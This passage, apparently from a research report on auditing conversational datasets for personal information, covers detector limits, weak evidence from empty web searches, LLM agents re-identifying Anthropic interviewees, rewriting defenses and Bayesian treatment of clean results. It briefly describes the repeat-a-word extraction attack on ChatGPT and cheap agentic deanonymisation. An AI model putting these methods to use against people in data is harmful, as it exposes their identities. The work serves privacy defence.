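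The only screened dataset has the highest rate, but the rates are based on different definitions of personal information. Azure flagged celebrities and companies, while *Chatbot Confessions* deliberately left out public figures. *Chatbot Confessions* also had no separate categories for religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, because people usually reveal these indirectly and judging them is subjective. The same chat collection could have a high rate under one definition and a rate near zero under another, so a percentage quoted without its definition can mislead.

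Mollaeefar and colleagues call their 8.1% a lower bound, because people who share a conversation have presumably decided that others may see it. This is a reasonable argument that the rate is higher in private chats, but it doesn't account for the detector's mistakes. The detector agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time. That figure counts false alarms and misses together, so we can't tell from it whether 8.1% is too high or too low, even for the shared chats.

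The rate also varied by platform: it was 7.0% for ChatGPT, 9.8% for Gemini and 36.8% for Copilot. The overall figure mostly describes ChatGPT, which supplied 87% of the conversations. About three-quarters of the individual problems were low-risk, such as a single detail that would identify nobody by itself, but 2,231 were high-risk or critical, including passwords, health records and details about children.

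In conversations of more than about 15,000 characters, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. A checker who read only the opening of each long conversation would miss most of them.

### What remains after people's statements are removed

Zaman and Garimella also tested whether a model could infer traits that users had not stated. They used the Llama model to delete messages in which people declared their age, gender, religion or similar facts, and then gave the same model the remaining messages of 1,057 users. They scored its guesses with F1, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size:

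| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | A simpler statistical model | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is less surprising because many of the Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese, which a filter for personal statements would not remove. According to the study's introduction, software removed place names and other names, but according to its methods section, this software was used only to count disclosures. If the names stayed in, the text may have included some users' mentions of their own cities.

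The guesses also relied heavily on stereotypes. The model tended to label people with technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as American. It classified only half of the women as women and put no user over 45 in the right age bracket. Someone's country and gender aren't nearly enough to identify them, and some of these guesses would mislead anyone who tried.

Even so, the filter had passed every one of these messages. It checked each message separately for explicit statements, while the model guessed from a person's whole history. For half of the users whose gender or country the model got right and kept right, the first 5% of the history was enough. A dataset that keeps each user's conversations together therefore reveals more than the same messages would if nobody could tell which ones came from the same person.

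### Personal details in filtered ChatGPT prompts

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible answers to help improve its models. OpenAI says it first runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter model to remove personal information. The contractors don't see user names. But Cox examined internal documents and several real prompts, and found that some could still contain sensitive or personal information.

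OpenAI says in its description of Privacy Filter that the model can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references to private matters. Contractors have instructions to report any personal information they come across, so the company evidently expects them to find some.

The report gives no rate. Cox doesn't quote any of the prompts, to protect the people who supplied them. Some of the personal context comes from a summary of the user's earlier chats, which OpenAI sometimes places above the prompt and which may mention where the user lives. Cox therefore shows that personal details reach the reviewers, but not how often Privacy Filter fails.

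### Searching with a different detector

With one exception, the finds in screened conversations came from a method other than the publisher's original detector. *Trust No Bot* used Azure on text that Presidio had cleaned, and Brigham and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model on an earlier release of the same dataset. Truffle Security tested whether keys worked. OpenAI's contractors read what Privacy Filter had let through. The exception is the donated histories, where the same Llama model did the filtering and the guessing, but as two different tasks.

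Running Presidio on WildChat again with the same settings would have found almost nothing, because Presidio had already removed whatever it could detect. The result would have looked clean even with a passport number still in the data.

Publishers can run a second detector themselves. After removing personal information, *ShareChat* ran an automated audit on its conversations and took out messages that the audit flagged as suspicious. It also dropped whole conversations that were mainly in languages its tools didn't support, which avoids presenting unsearched text as clean.

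A second detector adds more when it differs more from the first. Azure found email addresses that Presidio had missed, but it found nothing in the question about cannabis, because neither tool looks for drug use. Two detectors that search only for names and contact details can both pass a conversation that contains a working key to a lender's cloud account.

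## What does it show when a web search turns up no report of a problem?

Running a second detector over a million conversations takes computing time and some skill, so people often just read the dataset's paper and card, look through the discussion page where users post questions, and search the web for complaints. If they find none, they call the dataset clean.

If the records do contain a problem, such a search can find it only if all of these things have happened:

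1. Someone examined the dataset.
2. They noticed the problem.
3. They published it.
4. They named this dataset and this version of it.
5. They used words that the search matches.

Suppose the chances are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. These numbers are invented. The chance that a report exists and the search finds it is then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.084,

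or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the search finds nothing although the problem is there. If the search is treated as a detector, 8% is its recall.

Nobody has measured these chances, and the real product could be far higher for a famous dataset and close to zero for an obscure one. Even if the chance were 0.9 at each of the five steps, the product would be 0.59, so the search would still miss about two problems in five. Searching more carefully improves only the last step. If a checker tried every possible wording, the chance at that step would rise to 1, but the product would rise only from 8% to 10.5%.

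### Most datasets get little attention

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, counted 570,802 datasets on Hugging Face on December 1, 2025. They obtained details for 554,300 of them. The most downloaded 1% accounted for 87.3% of all downloads, and the other 549,000 or so datasets shared the rest. Few people will audit a dataset that hardly anyone uses, though people who download a dataset don't necessarily audit it.

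English-only datasets received 79% of downloads, and multilingual datasets that include English received another 12%. A collection of chats entirely in Turkish or Hindi therefore probably has even fewer outside readers who could spot a problem.

Licences can also discourage audits. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids users from trying to identify anyone in the data or to infer sensitive personal details about them. This protects the people in the conversations, but an auditor would have to break the rule to prove that a record identifies somebody. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) describes a milder case. The researchers had sorted messages by topic and weren't sure whether this counted as inferring sensitive details, so they asked the licensor in October 2026.

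When someone does examine a dataset, they usually look at only a small part of it. *Trust No Bot* checked about half a percent of WildChat, and only in English. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited 0.1% of CommonPool, a huge collection of captioned web images. Both found personal information, but they would have missed a rare problem that appeared only in the part they didn't examine.

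### Problems that people overlook or report privately

A web search can miss a problem that people have seen but not recognised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could lose its usual chat style when a user asked it to repeat one word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes produced passages of its training data, including one person's email signature with contact details. Several other researchers had found the same trick in August 2023, and at least one posted about it publicly, but they didn't realise that the strange text was training data. Nasr and colleagues didn't realise it at first either. A search for reports of leaked training data would probably have missed any such post, because the person who wrote it didn't know it described a leak.

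A known problem can also go unpublished for months. Nasr and colleagues found this one on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30, and then allowed 90 days for a fix before they published. For about 140 days, a web search for their findings would have turned up nothing.

That problem was in a model, but someone who finds personal information in a dataset has the same reason to contact its maintainers first, since publishing immediately would lead strangers to the records. If the maintainers remove the records quickly, the finder may see no need to publish at all.

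Even a published report can omit the details someone would search for. Ayrey withheld the names of the people and companies whose credentials turned up in the scan of Hugging Face. The report mostly groups the keys by the service they open, such as Google Cloud or Slack, rather than by the dataset that contained them. So the maintainer of an affected dataset could search for its name and miss a report whose totals include its keys. When the report came out in June 2026, Ayrey's company had also scanned storage buckets and found many more keys, but had not yet published those results.

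Withholding names was sensible because the keys still worked. But when auditors are careful in this way, a web search is less likely to find anything.

### Blank dataset cards

A dataset's card should be the easiest place to find a known problem. Hugging Face's suggested template has a "Personal and Sensitive Information" heading in the section on how the dataset was created. A separate section on considerations for using the data covers biases and other limitations.

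Two studies measured how often people fill in these sections. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, read a random sample of 321 cards. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, used a program to find the template's headings in every card and check whether any text followed them.

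| | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | July 2022 | March 2023 |
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 6,758 | 24,065 |
| Datasets with a card that isn't empty | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| Cards with text on how the dataset was created | 17% | 15% |
| Cards with text on considerations for use | 9% | 8% |

In March 2023, about 1,100 datasets, less than 5% of those on the site, had any text in the section where the template puts personal information. Some of that text will be about something else, such as who did the labelling. A program that matches headings can miss a statement elsewhere in the card, but human readers got almost the same percentages, so the program is unlikely to have caused most of the blanks. The counts are old. The number of datasets has since grown more than twentyfold, and documentation habits may have changed.

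Popular datasets have much fuller cards. Among datasets with cards, Yang and colleagues found text in all five main sections for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. But a section can contain text without mentioning personal information.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, read the download pages of 25 popular datasets on each of four websites to see what information they included. Of the 25 pages on Hugging Face, two covered confidentiality, and three covered biases or content that might offend or distress. Of the 75 pages on the other three sites, only two covered confidentiality, and none covered offensive content or bias. Some of these gaps are understandable, since only 38 of the 100 datasets were about people, and just four of those were on Hugging Face. The researchers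 also did not examine the papers that accompany many datasets, which may contain more information.

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), a list of 143 questions for checking what a dataset's documentation covers, has a sensible rule for missing information. One question is whether the documents mention that the people in the data gave consent. A "no" means only that the information is missing, and gives no signal about the dataset either way. A "yes" means that the documents mention the subject, not that the dataset meets any ethical standard. When Hutiri and colleagues applied the list to 114 datasets containing human voices, they found that only a few had documentation covering privacy, consent or harmful content. Anyone who assumed the others were free of such problems would be relying on documents that don't discuss them.

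### Corrections and copies

A report may describe a different version of the dataset from the one a checker has. According to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, the public version of WildChat-1M now leaves out conversations that *Trust No Bot* had flagged as personal or sensitive. This sounds more like the removal of particular conversations than a new search of the whole dataset, though the description is too short to be sure.

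After the correction, someone with the current version may find the old audit and worry about conversations that are no longer in the data. Someone who downloaded the data before the correction may read that the makers fixed the problem and wrongly assume that their own copy is fixed too. Both versions are called "WildChat-1M", so people can't tell from the name which one they have.

Datasets rarely come with a record of such changes. None of the 100 pages that Rondina and colleagues read had a list of corrections or an explanation of what happened to older versions. Only five of the 25 Hugging Face pages gave a contact for the owner, so a person who found a problem might not know whom to tell.

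Copies under other names are even harder to track. In the card for LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues say that software replaced people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". They warn that the software made some mistakes and promise improved versions. They also forbid users to share the dataset and reserve the right to require users to delete it. Another Hugging Face account nevertheless hosts a copy with the same card, including the ban on sharing. Improvements to the original will not reach that copy unless its owner updates it.

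Deleting the Brazilian lender's cloud key from LMSYS-Chat-1M would not remove it from copies of the dataset. A search for the name of one of those copies might find no complaints, because auditors usually write about the original.

Datasets built from other datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. A search for privacy problems in FLAN, for example, is unlikely to find reports about the Enron emails it contains.

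### What search engines miss

A search engine can show only pages it has indexed. Some pages are never indexed because no other site links to them, their owners have asked search engines not to index them, or they require a login, as most private chat groups do. A complaint that its author has deleted may leave no trace. Results also depend on the wording, the date and sometimes the searcher's location, so two people who think they are running the same search can see different pages.

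The number of results a search engine reports is a rough estimate that can change from one day to the next. It also includes pages unrelated to the dataset, because many instruction-tuning datasets share their names with other things. A search for "Alpaca toxic" may return advice about plants that poison alpacas, and a search for "Dolly" may return pages about the sheep or the country singer.

Auditors also use different terms. Some write "PII" and others "personal information", while Ayrey's report mostly uses "secrets" and "credentials". *Developing Story*, which found a source's phone number in WildChat, is a study of how journalists use chatbots, and its main title mentions neither WildChat nor privacy.

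Even finding the datasets takes several kinds of search. To compile their catalogue of 129, Zhang and colleagues searched dataset websites for phrases such as "prompt dataset" and found 60. They found 73 in papers at three large conferences, 21 in collections on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 14 on websites for sharing prompts. They then removed duplicates and unsuitable datasets. Even if they kept all 73 from the conference papers, someone who searched only those papers would have missed at least 56 of the final 129. Complaints are probably more scattered than datasets, because people who publish a dataset want others to find it.

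Nasr and colleagues measured how much a result can depend on where someone searches. They wanted to know how many of ChatGPT's outputs were copies of existing text. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte local archive and indexed it for exact-string searches. For 494 outputs, they also searched the web by hand, splitting each output into 50-token passages and entering every passage into Google.

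The program found 70 of the 494 outputs in the archive, and the hand search found 150 on the web. So at least 80 of the 424 outputs that the program did not find were on a public web page.

The two searches had different rules for a match, which probably explains part of the gap. The program counted an output only if exact 50-token matches covered at least 80% of it. The people searching Google accepted a passage that appeared almost word for word on some page. The figures therefore don't measure only the archive's coverage.

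Still, the archive had looked nearly complete. When the researchers tested how much copied text they would have found with smaller parts of it, each increase in size turned up less additional text. They estimated that doubling the archive would add only about 20%, but searching the web instead more than doubled the number of outputs found. As they point out, the estimate assumed that any new text would be similar in kind to the text they already had. A person looking for complaints about a dataset can make a similar mistake. If the fifth query returns the same pages as the first four, they may think they have seen everything, even though a different kind of query might find more.

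The 150 is probably too low as well, since Google doesn't index every page and some of the original pages may have disappeared. The search was also easy in one important respect, because the researchers knew the exact words to look for. Someone searching for a complaint has to guess how a stranger phrased it.

### When a web search is useful

The search is still worth doing because it takes a few minutes, and a report it finds can save days of work. For example, a checker who finds *Trust No Bot* knows which records in WildChat to read first. The report might concern an older version, but the checker can easily test this by looking for the same kind of detail in the current files.

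Finding nothing also means more when many people have studied a dataset. Take the invented numbers again, but suppose that ten teams have certainly examined the data. For each team, the chance of noticing the problem, publishing it, naming the dataset and using words that the search matches is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168. If the teams' chances are independent, the chance that the search finds at least one report is

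1 − (1 − 0.168)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

That is ten times the original 8%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the teams' chances aren't independent. If all ten use the same detector, they will tend to miss the same things, and if they all write "secrets" in their reports, a search for "privacy" may miss every one.

What the teams were studying also matters. Many researchers have used LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the best-known chat datasets, to train classifiers or count topics. They can process every conversation this way without anyone reading pasted code like the snippet that came with the lender's key.

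An explicit negative result is much better evidence than an absence of reports. *Trust No Bot*, for example, reports that none of the strings flagged as bank account numbers were real, and it describes which tool the researchers used, how many conversations they searched and what they did with the flags. When a web search finds no report of bank account numbers in another dataset, a reader doesn't know whether anybody has looked for them.

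## Can a web search show that nobody in a dataset can be identified?

A checker can search the web for the people in the records, using a name or a few details, instead of relying on someone else's audit. If a search finds nobody, the checker may conclude that the person is fictional, or real but impossible to identify.

Searching for a name is a poor way to tell real people from invented ones. Many real people, especially children, have no web page under their name, and a search for a misspelled name may return nothing even if the person is easy to find. A match is also weak evidence that the dataset refers to a real person, because almost any ordinary name a language model makes up for a sample email belongs to somebody.

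Searching is harder when a text contains only indirect details about a person. Suppose software has removed every name, address and number from an email written by an island's only midwife. A checker who doesn't know which island she lives on might search for midwives on a few islands, find no match and give up after ten minutes. But that result covers only the queries tried that day, and her patients could recognise her from the email without searching.

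The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, expects more than a web search. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, it tells organisations to assess data they consider anonymous with a "motivated intruder" test. They have to imagine a competent and determined person, such as a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner, who searches the internet and public records and questions people who may know more. The ICO's list of likely sources now includes AI chatbots.

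### Why removing names is not enough

Researchers have measured how often indirect identifiers single people out. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, ZIP code, gender and date of birth, and hospital datasets without names often included the last three. Five ZIP codes, two genders and 100 years of birthdays allow 5 × 2 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 combinations, but the list had only 54,805 voters, so most of them probably had a unique combination. Sweeney estimated that these three details were unique for 87% of Americans in the 1990 census, while Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* found 63% for the 2000 census. Film ratings can also identify people. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov,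 2008) studied ratings by roughly 480,000 Netflix subscribers, which Netflix had published without names. Eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. The paper also compares the dataset with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and reports very strong matches for two of them.

These methods needed tables with matching columns, which conversations don't have. A skilled investigator could identify a person from ordinary prose, but it might take hours. Language models that can search the web now do similar work in minutes.

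### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI that its Claude model had conducted with 125 scientists, 125 people in creative work and 1,000 people from the general workforce. The participants had agreed to the release, and the company had removed some identifying details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 24 transcripts of interviews with scientists in which a publication was mentioned. She used a language model with web search to find matching publications, then checked by hand the seven cases with very high confidence ratings and accepted six. Some of the six were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

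In the seventh case, the scientist's main project was probably still under review. The model had found earlier papers with similar methods and largely the same authors, so Li expects identification to become more likely once the new paper appears.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The system named 11 people. The researchers rejected two of these matches because the transcripts contradicted the academic profiles, which left nine out of 33. They acknowledge that they can't fully verify this rate.

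Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched for the people behind all 1,250 transcripts and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. Li, Wen and Li (2026), from the same research group, found 53 identifiable transcripts in the same collection in *LLM ANONYMIZATION AGAINST AGENTIC RE-IDENTIFICATION*, but they also counted cases that led to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors.

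| Study | Transcripts examined | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | A specific publication, checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | A named person whose profile fitted the transcript |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same person in repeated runs |
| Li, Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 53 | A person or small group, with evidence that could be verified |

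The rates of about a quarter in the first two studies apply only to scientists who had talked about their own research, not to the whole collection or to a dataset of cooking questions. None of the studies asked the interviewees to confirm the matches, so some accepted matches may be wrong.

Li told Anthropic about her findings the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson told Northeastern Global News that none of the published responses were attributed to an individual (*Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, 2026). Li points out that the interviewer had told general-workforce participants that their words would not be "personally attributed" to them, which could easily have sounded like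 a promise of anonymity. Consent affects whether the release was fair to the participants, but it doesn't prevent anyone from identifying them.

### A test with known answers

With real transcripts, researchers can't tell how many people they failed to find. Wen and Li therefore built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had publicly discussed their identity and work on Reddit. A language model wrote the interviews from details on web pages that those people had linked to. The researchers then removed direct identifiers and blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. When 30 human judges tried to tell some of the interviews from real Anthropic transcripts, they were right 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

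Wen and Li tested 15 systems, each a combination of a model and settings. The five best named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the 822 interviews. At least one system succeeded in 506 interviews, or 62%. The best system was right in about 397, so it missed about 109 people whom another system identified.

Everyone in the test had at least one public web page and had chosen to discuss their work online, so these percentages don't apply to the general population. The interviews also contained only about half of the details the researchers had collected about each person. Some of the 316 people whom no system named may therefore be impossible to identify from the text, and a better search might identify others.

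Lermen and colleagues ran a different test with known answers. They used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed direct identifiers from summaries of their posts. The system named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. The researchers warn that these people were probably easier to find than most pseudonymous users, because they had never tried to hide.

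Wen and Li also tested whether ordinary name masking would help. They ran Presidio, the tool WildChat's makers had used, on 143 of the synthetic interviews. At least one system still named the right person in 85.3% of them.

This figure depends heavily on how they chose the sample. They took only interviews that at least one of 12 systems had already solved, grouped them by how many systems had solved them, and drew at random from each group. The success rate before masking was therefore 100% by design. The sample also contained a large share of easy cases. The best systems had solved about 97% of it, compared with about 78% of all 506 interviews that any system had solved. The result shows that masking names protected few of the people who were already identifiable, but it doesn't measure the risk for an average interview.

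Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, scored 85.3% by itself on the masked interviews. The combined figure for all 12 systems should be higher, unless the other 11 found nobody that Kimi K3 missed, which would be surprising.

Masking failed so often because it changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in place most indirect identifiers, such as a job, a project and a period of time.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

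A search that identifies nobody can lead to a name when it is repeated. On their first pass through the real transcripts, Wen and Li found 60 cases in which the model had found only the Anthropic dataset itself. When they reran these, 11 led to a named person. Some of those names may have been wrong, but a checker who stopped after the first run would not have seen them.

Li, Wen and Li repeated searches for 17 rewritten transcripts with each of three models, and the outcomes differed in only three of 51 pairs on the same day and four of 51 on different dates. They had rewritten these transcripts to prevent identification, so most searches probably failed both times. Such agreement is weak evidence of how consistently a search finds someone who can be found.

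The choice of searcher matters more. In AgentDoxx, GPT-5 Mini named 24.8% of the people when it had little time to reason and 38.7% when it had more. The differences were larger on the sample with masked names, where GPT-4.1 Mini found 26.6% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, found 79.0%. GPT-4.1 Mini came out in April 2025 and GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026. The gap isn't entirely due to progress in those 15 months, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new. But a checker using GPT-4.1 Mini could have called most of these people safe, and a reader with GPT-5.6 Terra could have found most of them soon afterwards.

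Most failures happened because the search never reached the right page. When the person's name appeared in the results, the systems identified them 91.2% of the time, but even the most successful system found the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. A human checker has the same difficulty, because they also have to think of a query that leads to the right page.

People in some occupations are also much harder to find. When only high-confidence answers are counted, the systems found professors in 51% of attempts on average and actors in 6%. Wen and Li think this is because a professor's research area and publications point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits. A dataset with a low overall rate can therefore still include a few people at high risk of being identified.

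A language model may also return no name because it declined to give one. Lermen and colleagues counted 22 "refusals or abstentions" among their 33 scientists. An abstention is weak evidence that a person is hard to find, but a refusal is not evidence of that. When Wen and Li told the models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named none of the 143 people correctly, even though the right name had appeared in its search results for 62% of them.

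Blocking web search doesn't remove the risk of identification either. Three models without web access still identified 15–28% of the 822 people from what they had learned in training.

Even a thorough search can become outdated. The scientist with the unpublished paper may be hard to identify this year but easy to identify next year, even if the transcript stays the same. In a similar example from the ICO, a public authority releases statistics about a programme three years in a row but refuses in the fourth, partly because the programme has fewer participants and partly because news coverage has made them easier to recognise. The ICO therefore advises organisations to repeat their assessment when technology or the available public data changes.

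Some of the information that identifies people isn't on the web. A colleague may know who was on long-term sick leave, and a relative may recognise a family quarrel. The ICO asks organisations to consider such knowledge where there is a reasonable basis for expecting someone to have it. A checker who knows nobody in the dataset can't test for this knowledge with a search engine. The checker may also read only one message at a time, while someone with a user's whole chat history could infer traits such as their country and gender.

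### False matches and people nobody found

Searches also make people look identifiable when they aren't. In Wen and Li's first pass and reruns, the model linked 72 real transcripts to a named person, but only 42 of these matches passed the repeated checks. The one other verified match came from a separate method. Common jobs were a particular problem because a description such as "freelance 3D character artist" fits many people.

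In AgentDoxx, only 18–45% of the names suggested by the six strongest systems were right. When the researchers kept only names that a system proposed with high confidence, 89–97% were right. But this filter also discarded correct names, so a checker who uses it to reduce false matches will miss more of the people who can be identified.

False matches are a bigger problem in datasets where few people can be found. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, which here is the share of proposed names that are correct. Written with simpler symbols, it is

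precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

Here π is the share of people who have a match to find. For those people, t is the chance that the searcher names the right person and w the chance that it names a wrong one. For everyone else, f is the chance that it names somebody anyway. Suppose that only 5% of the people in a dataset have a match, that the searcher names half of them correctly, and that w and f are both 5%. These numbers are invented. Precision is then

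0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0025 + 0.0475) ≈ 33%,

so two out of three names are wrong, mostly because the searcher has so many chances to make a mistake about the other 95%. A dataset full of invented characters would have an even lower π. A reported match in such a dataset needs careful checking before anyone calls it a privacy breach, and publishing a wrong name could attach one person's illness or complaints about a boss to somebody else.

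The searches also didn't identify most of the real interviewees. Wen and Li verified no match for 1,207 of the 1,250 transcripts, although their strict rule may have excluded some correct matches. In an older study, Narayanan and Shmatikov found no convincing match for nearly all of the other film fans they tried. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, describes a later test by Sweeney on volunteers who had shared their DNA data. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, gender and date of birth, and Sweeney named 241, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. The other 58% had given the same three details, so a particular searcher may fail to find someone even when the details seem identifying.

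The ICO asks whether somebody is reasonably likely to identify a person, given the cost, time and technology involved. It doesn't ask organisations to reduce the risk to zero, and it doesn't treat a lucky guess as identification. A serious search that identifies nobody can therefore support a judgment that the risk is low. The support is stronger if the checker reports which records, tools and dates the search covered, and how often the same method found people whose identities were already known.

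### Rewriting the text

If masking names is not enough, a publisher can rewrite the details that identify people. Li, Wen and Li's AURA system uses language models to find revealing passages, replace them with less specific wording, and choose a version that hides the person while keeping as much useful information as possible.

They tested it on the 53 identifiable Anthropic transcripts, using three models to search for the interviewees. To measure usefulness, they listed facts about each person's background and facts about what the person did or thought. They then paired every fact in the first list with every fact in the second, and counted the pairs in which both facts were still recoverable from the rewritten text. For example, an interview that kept 80% of its background facts and 95% of the others would keep 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the pairs.

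| Treatment | Matched by GPT-5.1 | Matched by GPT-5.4-mini | Matched by Gemini-3-Flash | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| An earlier anonymiser based on a language model | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the open model Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
| DP-MLM, strongest setting tested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

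DP-MLM replaces words partly at random, which gives a mathematical privacy guarantee. At its strongest setting, it protected everyone but kept none of the facts. AURA offers no such guarantee, but it greatly reduced the number of matches and kept about three-quarters of the pairs. Other versions of AURA that also adapted their search for revealing details to each transcript gave similar results, with zero to seven matches.

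The row for Qwen3.5-27B also shows how a search can miss people who can be identified. Testing those rewritten transcripts with only Gemini-3-Flash would have found nobody, but GPT-5.4-mini found seven people. Even for Gemini-3-Flash alone, the 95% confidence interval for zero matches out of 53 extends to 6.7%.

In AgentDoxx, Wen and Li tried a cruder form of rewriting that replaced true details with plausible false ones. The systems' average accuracy on the 143 selected interviews fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, and for 44 interviews, no system could name the person. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details could also lead a searcher to the wrong person.

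Rewriting can also make a training dataset less accurate. AURA mostly makes details more general, but human judges found false information in about 13% of the rewritten passages they assessed. In an instruction-tuning dataset, changing a detail in the request can make a correct answer wrong. If a user asks about a medicine dose for a 70-year-old and the rewrite says only "an adult", the original answer may no longer be safe to train a model on.

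## How much should a search that finds nothing change one's estimate?

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. Scientists often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but taken literally, this is wrong. If a dataset contained many phone numbers, a good search would probably find some, so finding none is a reason to think they aren't there. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the search was to find them if they were there.

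In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warn against a common mistake in medicine. Researchers often call a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, as if it had shown that there is none. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers cared about, if that difference was real, but they still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

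### Bayes' rule for a clean result

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If 100 of 200 datasets contain a real passport number, and a search has a 90% chance of finding the number when it is there, the search would find it in 90 of those datasets and miss it in 10. It would also find nothing in the 100 datasets without one. Since 10 of the 110 clean results are wrong, a clean result lowers the probability that a dataset contains a passport number from 50% to 10/110, or about 9%.

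The earlier example of a web search for complaints used an invented 0.08 chance of success. A search with that chance misses the problem in 92 of the 100 datasets that have it, so 92 of the 192 clean results are wrong. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of a problem only from 50% to 48%.

In general, if p is the probability of a problem before the search and s is the chance that the search finds a problem that exists, the probability after a clean result is

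p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

The rule is simpler when stated in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A clean result multiplies the odds of a problem by 1 − s.

This version assumes that someone checks every flag, so the search never reports a problem that isn't there. If it reports such false problems with probability f, the multiplier becomes (1 − s)/(1 − f). In the trial that Altman and Bland criticised, s was 5%. f was also about 5%, because the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a "significant" result about that often when the treatments don't differ. The multiplier was therefore 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the saying was right for that trial, and the result should not have changed anyone's opinion.

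If s is greater than f, a clean result is always some evidence of absence, though it may be very little. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, the probability before a search must equal the average of the possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if finding a passport number would raise the probability, not finding one must lower it.

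The starting probability matters as much as the search:

| Probability before the search | After a clean result, s = 0.08 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 48% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 66% | 16% |

A cautious starting estimate would be 95% that a million real chats contain at least one person's email address. Even if a search with a 0.9 chance of finding such an address found nothing, the chats would still probably contain one. A checker who gets no hits on such data should first suspect the script. It may have read the wrong column, or the model doing the checking may have refused every request, as Llama-2 did in the moderation test on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

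The chance of success, s, is also not the same as the detector's recall. Recall is the chance of finding each case, whereas s is the chance of finding at least one. If there are k cases and the detector misses each one independently,

s = 1 − (1 − recall)ᵏ.

A detector with 30% recall has a 30% chance of finding a case if the dataset contains one, and a 97% chance of finding at least one if it contains ten, assuming it detects each case independently. So a clean result from a mediocre detector can be good evidence that a dataset doesn't contain many cases, but poor evidence that it contains none. If the misses aren't independent, even the first conclusion may fail. For example, if all ten cases are Turkish phone numbers and the detector recognises only American ones, it will miss all ten.

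### The rule of three

A checker who reads a random sample doesn't need to guess s, because the size of the sample determines it. Suppose that somebody reads 1,000 random records from a dataset of 52,000, about the size of Alpaca, and finds no personal information. If a share q of all the records contain some, the chance that n random records contain none is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

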